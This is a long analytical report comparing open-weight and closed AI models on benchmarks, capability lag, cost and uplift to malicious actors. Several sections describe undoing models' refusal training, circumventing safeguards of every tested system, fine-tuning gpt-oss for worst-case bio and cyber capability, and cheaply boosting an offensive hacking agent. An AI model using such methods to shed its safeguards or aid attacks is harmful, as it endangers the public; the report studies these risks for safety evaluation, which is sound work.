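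The flaw is fairly simple. The program copies up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, so an attacker can overwrite the next 304 bytes of memory. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, involves comparisons that give contradictory results when two numbers are very far apart. Only one of the eight models explained that flaw completely, and Kimi K2 explained part of it.

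Mythos had received a program's source code and a general instruction to find a vulnerability. Fort gave his models only the function that contained the flaw, with some explanation of what it did. For OpenBSD, he also prompted them to consider how the comparisons behaved when the numbers wrapped around, which is central to the flaw. Fort acknowledged these hints and said that his results were an upper limit on what the models would find unaided.

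When Fort later showed seven of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, they correctly called it safe in only 6 of 19 runs. The original test could not reveal this weakness, because a model that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have passed. In real use, even a model that wrongly flagged only 10% of safe functions would raise about 100 false alarms in a program with 1,000 functions.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether seeing only the relevant code had made the task easier. Semgrep, which also sells security software, tested three leading closed models and two it classed as open-source, giving them either the whole file or just the flawed function. It ran each model eight times on each flaw. No model gave a fully correct account of a flaw in any of the 80 whole-file runs. With just the function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of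 how it worked in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six.

The task was clearly easier when the models were shown the relevant code. But the closed models struggled with whole files too, so this experiment gives no reason to think that open models were especially bad at the search. It does undermine the argument that if small models recognise the flaw, they could have found it.

Fort replies that a good scaffold can narrow the search before a model sees any code. In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, AISLE built such a scanner around GPT-5.4-nano, a small but closed model, and found the FreeBSD flaw again. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar repeated the work with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result. AISLE has not claimed to have found the OpenBSD flaw again this way.

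AISLE's strongest evidence comes from its full commercial system. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that the system found more than 200 publicly catalogued flaws. The system found six in the widely used program curl after Mythos had examined the code and found one. This is good evidence that engineering and expertise can make up for a weaker model when searching for flaws, but not that a cheap model alone matches Mythos. Fort's original study also did not test whether any model could build a working attack.

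### A claim that held up: GLM-5.1

Noah Lebovic, a security researcher, tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 on ten systems with flaws that his team had found but not published. One flaw had allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. To get a perfect score, the model had to find and exploit the flaw by itself. Lebovic (2026) reports in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that GLM-5.1 did better overall than Claude Opus 4.6.

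The models could not have memorised these flaws, and the test revealed differences between models with similar public benchmark scores. A large Qwen 3.5 model with good public scores did badly. If Z.ai distilled GLM-5.1 from Opus 4.6, as some people allege, the result also counts against the view that a student can never beat its teacher. That makes distillation a less convincing explanation of K3's poor cyber results.

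Lebovic said that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still ahead of GLM-5.1, and that his tests did not represent everything a model can do. He used only ten scenarios, and refusals may have lowered the closed models' scores somewhat. So GLM-5.1 matched a recent leading model on new tasks in one field, which is more than most announcements establish.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports a similar result for a common website flaw that lets one user see another's records. An open-weight model found more of these flaws than Mythos, with a smaller share of false alarms, at $4.29 a run. Semgrep graded Mythos differently from the other models, so the exact margin is uncertain.

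### Questions for the next announcement

Six questions separated the sound claims from the unsound ones:

- Can an outsider run the model and get the same score? Reflection 70B failed here within days, and failed so quickly because its weights were public.
- Is the difference larger than the difference between two runs of the same model? On a 30-problem test, a lead of one or two problems in a single run means very little.
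- Could the model have seen the questions? Tests written after its release, or never published, are safer.
- Who chose the benchmarks, and which fields did they leave out?
- Did both models face the same task, with the same hints and tools, and did the test include cases with nothing to find?
- Which model represents the frontier, and on what date?

It is hard for one test to do well on both the first and third questions. Anyone can repeat a public test, but its items may end up in training data. A private test like Lebovic's stays new only because outsiders cannot check it. Independent institutes can reduce this problem by keeping private tests and running every developer's models on them under the same conditions.

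## Whether followers catch up or the leaders keep their distance

Tests of a single model on a single date, such as those of Kimi K3, cannot show whether followers are catching up with the leaders. The argument from cheap enhancements rests on the assumption that they are, because its fifth premise is that the leaders benefit less than followers from the same techniques. If the leaders benefit just as much, everyone's models improve and the gap stays the same.

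### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe how falling costs affect rich and poor developers with a simple formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts that money into operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a converts those operations into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. Chips and algorithms improve over time, so the same money buys better performance each year.

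This produces the access and performance effects mentioned earlier. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so many more people could afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance. A developer with $1,000 could train a better program in 2021 than in 2017, and so could a developer with $100 million.

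Pilz and colleagues describe how one capability spreads across three kinds of actor. A company that spends heavily on compute reaches it first, a mid-sized firm can afford it later, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large company has a much better model, so the others have gained the capability without catching up.

The price of using a model has fallen in a similar way. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in the three years to 2026.

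The basic model assumes that every developer keeps its spending constant, gets each improvement at the same time as the others, and uses only models it trained itself. It also assumes that better performance is always worth having. Pilz and colleagues find that the results change when they relax these assumptions.

Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain and followers can catch up. A ceiling can also be practical, when further improvement stops being useful. A voice-controlled device with a fixed list of commands does not become more useful when it gets better at recognising rare words. Even near a ceiling, a small advantage can be valuable in direct competition, such as financial trading.

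Unequal access to improvements mostly favours the leaders, who keep some discoveries to themselves and sometimes design their own chips. They have also increased their spending much faster than other developers. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in computing in 2020 by one estimate, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

Released model weights help followers. Someone who downloads a model benefits from a training run they could never have afforded, so how far they trail the leaders depends on what the developer chooses to release rather than on their own budget.

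### What a tenfold advantage is worth in months

Effective compute is the number of operations a developer uses, adjusted for how efficiently its methods use them. A training method that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles a developer's effective compute. If the leader has G times as much effective compute as the follower, and the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the follower's capability lag is:

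lag in months = 12 × log G / log g

Suppose G and g are both 10. The follower then has as much effective compute today as the leader had a year ago, so the lag is 12 months. The table shows the effect of various changes, with the frontier's growth held at tenfold a year.

| Change | Leader's advantage afterwards | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 12 months |
| A technique triples both developers' effective compute | 10 times | 12 months |
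| A technique triples only the follower's | 3.3 times | about 6 months |
| A technique triples only the leader's | 30 times | about 18 months |
| For one year, the follower's grows only fivefold | 20 times | about 16 months |

These figures are illustrations, but they show why a large gain from an enhancement is not enough to close the gap. A technique that tripled everyone's effective compute would be a major advance, but it would not change the lag. The follower's gain can also be temporary. If only the follower has the technique at first and the leader adopts it half a year later, the lag returns to 12 months.

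### Which techniques help followers more

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this unequal benefit as the deciding condition. It starts from a real gap about as large as the one in the example. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. The essay then considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the compute might make up the difference.

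The poorer lab could invent better methods. A shortage of chips encourages researchers to look for ways to save compute, and a risky idea costs less to try when the training run is small. DeepSeek was short of chips when it developed the GRPO algorithm. But AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a richer lab can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Early-career research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer, the discovery of scaling laws and the first reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

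Copying a technique is cheaper than inventing it. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team's system scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. But copying still takes time. A lab that understood a new technique on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. Copying also hasn't spared MiniMax and Zhipu AI the cost of research, since they still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Leaders copy too, and they can read the papers and study the weights that open developers publish.

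Distillation is the enhancement most likely to help followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, though it admits that the evidence is patchy. The essay concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. As described earlier, researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes.

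On a reasonable reading of the evidence, premise 5 is plausible for distillation but has little support for reinforcement learning, scaffolds or extra test-time compute. A leader can apply all of these to a stronger base model, with more chips, and Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model gained more from each hour of reinforcement learning.

### Measurements of the lag

Most measurements use open-weight models to represent the followers. Researchers take the best open-weight model, look up when a closed model first did as well, and count the time between. Epoch AI did this in October 2025 with its Capabilities Index and published an update in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The most recent measurement, dated 3 December 2026, is in Raschka's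 *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and uses an index by Artificial Analysis.

Other measurements cover particular skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results of the British government's tests. In October 2026, Barry used a cyber-skills version of Epoch's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built furniture. CAISI, the American testing institute, has also estimated the lag of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

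| Source | Period or date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Several benchmarks | 3 months |
| AISI | 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
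| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| CAISI | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Followers trail the leaders by about three or four months on the broad indexes and by about half a year on most of the narrower tests. Some of the difference between these estimates is real, but some comes from how the researchers measure the lag.

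### Counting from release or day by day

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag, counted from Fable 5.1's release, had grown to 93 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops.

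A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than an average over time. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every 120 days and is always 64 days behind at release. The lag rises from 64 days to 184 before each new release, so the average is 124 days, nearly twice the lag at release. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch's 2026 estimate is an average over every day from January to late May.

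The measured lag also depends on how researchers define catching up. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When it instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

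Even the stricter rule understates how far open models lag, because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the closed record stands at 147 until a new model raises it to 150 in August. An open model that scores 148 the following January is five months behind by this rule because it has passed the old record, even though it has not yet matched the August model.

The rise from three months to four between Epoch's two studies is weak evidence that followers have fallen further behind. The 2025 study estimated the lag at 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It also averaged over levels of performance instead of days.

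### The choice of benchmarks

In June 2026, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through open models' shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index. The line reached zero on the date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, but he did not take the prediction seriously. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months for the whole period. He noted that much of the models' overall improvement had been in coding. On 3 December, Raschka found open models 93 days behind, although on a different Artificial Analysis index.

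Developers can also train for the benchmarks they expect by building tasks that closely resemble public tests, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it. Epoch acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. The seven-month lag on furniture assembly also suggests a longer lag, since developers have little reason to train for that test.

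Measured lags also tend to be longer on longer tasks. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step network attack described earlier, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in cyber skills. The network result is closer to CAISI's figure of eight months.

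AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a cyber skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months in July 2026. But AISI cautioned that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber skills it had ever measured. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Barry's later estimate of six to seven months, for GLM-5.3, uses different tests, so it doesn't show whether the cyber lag grew again after July.

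### Models that nobody outside can test

All these measurements begin when the public, or at least a tester, can use a model. Leading developers may already have had an equally strong model for months. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, which they assume happened in mid-February 2026.

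A delay of this length can make the true lag about twice the gap between release dates. If a leader keeps a finished model for 114 days before releasing it, and a follower releases an equally good one 95 days after that, the follower finished up to 209 days after the leader. The true lag is shorter if the follower also waited before releasing its model.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that such delays cannot explain why open models now seem to catch up faster, because GPT-4's delay was longer than the one they assume for Mythos. This is a fair point about the trend, although it rests on only two models, and it does not shorten the current lag. Leaders can also keep their best model for selected customers. That model may then never appear in a public index, and followers lose the chance to train their own models on its outputs.

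### A shorter lag can hide a constant distance

A lag in months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If the frontier's effective compute grew a hundredfold each year instead of tenfold, a tenfold advantage would amount to a lead of six months instead of twelve, even though the follower's share of the leader's compute would be the same.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they chose suitable benchmarks and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that started the era. They found that this time halved from one era to the next. The updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

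This is good evidence that capabilities now reach open models faster, but each time the leaders had already released newer models. OpenAI had released o3 by the time the updated R1 matched o1-preview, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 four days before Kimi K2.6 came out.

Leading developers are also releasing models more often. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average interval between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. A follower that always stayed two releases behind would have seen its lag shrink from 14 months to eight and then to less than four. Whether it also came closer in ability would depend on how much each release improved on the last.

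Points on an index measure distance more directly than months do. In early 2026 the average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the gap looks about twice as large in points as in months. The generous rules for what counts as catching up probably explain much of this discrepancy.

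Mozilla's figures, as reported by Business Standard, suggest that the lead of closed models shrinks and grows in a cycle. That lead was 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August and almost nothing in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. By July 2026 it was 3.3 points. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a leading lab finds a new approach and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. One would expect this from Pilz and colleagues' model if new techniques reach the leaders first.

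Gaps between models' scores shrink near a benchmark's ceiling. If one model scores 98% and another 96%, they are only two points apart, but the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes. A very small gap can mean that the followers have caught up, or that the test has become too easy to separate the models.

Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Dborin's straight line is a reason to be cautious about such extrapolations.

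### How much of the catching up is cheap

The measured lag is shorter than the difference in compute alone would produce. In the worked example, a tenfold advantage was worth 12 months. At the same assumed growth rate, a lag of four to six months corresponds to an advantage in effective compute of only 2.2 to 3.2 times. If followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, they must be getting a three- to fivefold benefit from other sources. That fits Epoch's guess about distillation, but part of the apparent benefit may come from copied techniques, training for benchmarks, or the leaders' delays in releasing models. The estimate would also change if the frontier's effective compute grew faster or slower than tenfold a year.

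Estimates of training compute help to separate the effect of cheap enhancements from that of followers' own large training runs. Open models came closest to the frontier in 2024, mainly because Meta used as much compute as a leader to train Llama 3.1-405B. For a few weeks, that model was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. Its training took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

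DeepSeek's progress in 2025 is much better evidence for enhancement. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to compare two DeepSeek models with a leading closed model from the same time.

| Date | DeepSeek's model | Training compute | Score | Leading closed model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 133.1 | o1 | 142.8 |
| Late 2025 | V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |

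DeepSeek gained 13 points in about a year, while its models' training compute rose by only about a quarter. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better methods, and DeepSeek's own reports point to post-training. The leaders were using reinforcement learning too, and the closed models gained 11 points over the same period, so the gap narrowed only from 9.7 points to 7.

These enhancements were cheap compared with building a new frontier model, but they were not cheap for a small lab. DeepSeek already owned the base model.

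Followers have since gone back to larger training runs. Moonshot used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and almost twice as much for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V4 Pro as it did for V3. These companies would have had less reason to pay for the extra pretraining if enhancements alone were enough to keep up.

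The models that set the open-weight record in these studies, from Llama and DeepSeek to Kimi and GLM, also came from developers that pretrain their own models, and none was a small lab's cheap fine-tune of someone else's. The published lags therefore mostly measure how far well-funded labs trail the leaders. Developers of open-weight models are not necessarily short of compute. Amazon, which designs its own AI chips, released the leading American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Raschka found that Ergo was 175 days behind at release, almost three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release.

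The lag of open-weight models could also change while followers' capabilities stayed the same. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved away from its earlier commitment to release its own. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag would grow even though Moonshot's models were as good as before.

Epoch thinks the gap in capabilities has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute has too. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow over the next two or three years, since American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each while export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to chips. Leaders can also use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and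 Chinese AI may already be widening.

### The lag for individuals and small labs

Individuals are further behind because they cannot run the largest open models. According to Mozilla's report, as described by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on Artificial Analysis's index, about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 40, about 23 points below. Mozilla suggests using at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, and running it with vLLM, a program for running language models, requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

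A 2025 study by Epoch estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year. An individual may therefore be more than half a year behind a well-funded trailing lab. Epoch's estimate may make small models look better than they are, because distilled models are often weaker outside popular tests.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for small labs that enhance other people's models. Their lag should fall between the trailing labs' and individuals', since small labs can rent enough chips to run a large open model but can rarely afford to train one. An enhancement may put such a lab ahead on one task for a while, but to stay ahead it would need to find techniques that the model's developer and the frontier labs could not adopt as easily.

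Older capabilities keep getting cheaper even if followers stay a constant distance behind the leaders. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. A user who needs only that level of capability can get it for just over half the price, however far the leading models have advanced.

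## What malicious actors gain

The last premise of the argument from cheap enhancements is that malicious actors can use them too. This is plainly true in the sense that a criminal can download the same model, scaffold or training code as a student. But the premise matters only if the enhancement lets the criminal do more harm, and a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that it does.

### Real gain

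Malicious actors gain from an enhanced model when it lets them do harm that they could not do with freely available alternatives. These alternatives include search engines, textbooks, published attack software, unenhanced open models, and any closed model they can get help from. The enhanced model may let them carry out attacks they previously lacked the skill for, or more attacks in the same time.

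Suppose an actor has a 4% chance of carrying out a certain attack with a search engine, 9% with an ordinary open model and 10% with an enhanced version of that model. The enhanced model raises the chance by six percentage points over the search engine, but only one of those points comes from the enhancement.

This way of measuring can miss a large increase that builds up over several releases. If ten open models appear one after another and each raises the chance by two percentage points over the last, no single release looks important, but together they add 20 points. A government therefore has to track the total increase as well as the increase from each release.

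### Refusals and ability

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to AISI, people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. Doing so gives them access to capabilities the model already had, without adding new ones.

Test scores can make it hard to tell whether a model has become more capable or has only stopped refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on questions about biological threats. Human experts scored about 20%. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training it scored higher than the experts, but much of the increase came from the model no longer refusing.

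How much malicious actors gain from removing refusals depends on how well the refusals worked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from language models despite the safeguards. For those people, a model without refusals would have added little.

Some closed models have since become harder to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around one model's safeguards as the other's. The institute still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. If closed models keep getting harder to misuse, an open model without refusals will become more useful to malicious actors even if its own abilities stay the same.

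### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous an attacker could make it. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on compute but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train one version for biology and another for cyberattacks.

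They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier and judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point better on the fourth. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the team had created training data for that skill.

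Training for cyberattacks helped even less. After practising on 264 hacking puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the team gave it hints. The models usually failed because they used time poorly, had trouble with tools or stopped too soon, which are general weaknesses of agents. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on successful examples and choosing among several attempts, but neither added more than four points.

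OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. But few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, so the small improvement in cyber skills is informative.

The test may still have missed some of what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and simple scaffolds, and they did not put back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They also compared their enhanced model with rival open models that had not been enhanced in the same way. This probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because an attacker might be able to enhance those models too.

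### A hacking agent improved for $36

A university-led team got a much larger improvement for very little money. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an agent built on an open-weight Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights. The agent solved an average of 58% of 36 puzzles in one attempt. The puzzles came from a hacking competition for high-school students, and each required finding a hidden piece of text.

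The team then allowed itself eight hours on a single H100 chip, which cost less than $36. It spent this compute on several kinds of enhancement, including more attempts, longer attempts, revised prompts and further training on the agent's own successes. No human expert or stronger model helped. The best result was more than 40% above the starting score:

0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81

The agent went from solving about 21 of the 36 puzzles to at least 29. But the starting score is based on one attempt per puzzle and the best result on several, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts.

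Attackers can often retry in practice too. An attacker with a copy of a program on their own computer can restart it as often as they like, and usually knows at once when an attack has worked. But a live system may lock an account or alert its owner after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found that gains on a small budget came mainly in the first situation.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. If each attempt on a live system had a 1% chance of being noticed, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of making all 367 unnoticed would be:

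0.99³⁶⁷ ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

The two studies are compatible. Wei and colleagues used easier puzzles and an older model, while OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent before the experiment, so it had less room to improve.

### What a new open model added in 2026

Since those experiments, open models have improved at cyberattacks mainly through their developers' own work. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, and refused none of the tasks.

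In a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios. The gap was much smaller in Anthropic's tests, where GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos. Anthropic has argued for restrictions on Chinese labs, but it had no obvious reason to make its own model look barely better than a rival's. The two results probably differ because open models fall further behind on long attacks than on single flaws, as they did in AISI's tests.

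These tests differ from OpenAI's, so the scores can't be compared directly. But an attacker who spent a million dollars fine-tuning gpt-oss in 2025 would probably have gained less than one who waited a year and downloaded GLM-5.3 for free. For cyberattacks, malicious actors seem to benefit most from enhancements that well-funded labs build into their models before release.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

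If a model has never learned something, removing its refusals will not reveal it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9% from the final stage.

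The unfiltered model correctly answered about half of the multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The filtered models did worse, and they did no better than chance on a version of the test that was harder to pass by guessing. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models still resisted the fine-tuning after about 10,000 steps, when the test ended.

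That is a large improvement, but the test involved little fine-tuning. It used 0.055% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at the earlier rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The experiment therefore can't show how the models would hold up against a well-funded group, although such a group would also need to find suitable text.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous text that a user supplied with a question. A second kind of safeguard helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can look up the text could also read it without the model, so the gain in that case may be small.

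Milder filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's pretraining. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

Later work has both extended and challenged the result:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They combined filtering with training that actively suppressed the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Bringing a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as it did after filtering alone.
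- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied filtering to specialised models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at modelling them without harming their performance on other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models.
- Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested O'Brien and colleagues' models and found that the filtered model's advantage could shrink or reverse for reasons unrelated to what it had learned.

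The last finding is a serious reason not to treat filtering as a guarantee. However, it comes from short runs of 293 updates, and in the closest comparison the filtered model still scored lower on new questions, at 54% against 60%. Filtering probably makes dangerous knowledge harder to restore, but nobody has shown how much harder for a model near the frontier.

Leaving dangerous material out of training data would be harder to apply to cyberattacks. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good general assistant, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it, and writing and repairing software are among the main reasons people use these models.

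### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people work with living cells, which multiple-choice questions can't show. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

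The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble the core of producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% and 19%, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

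Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis designed after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

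Studies conducted on computers have found much larger effects. In Zhang's study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have.

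A good written plan evidently does not turn a novice into a capable laboratory worker. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants could not always recognise the mistakes. Using the models more did not make them more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

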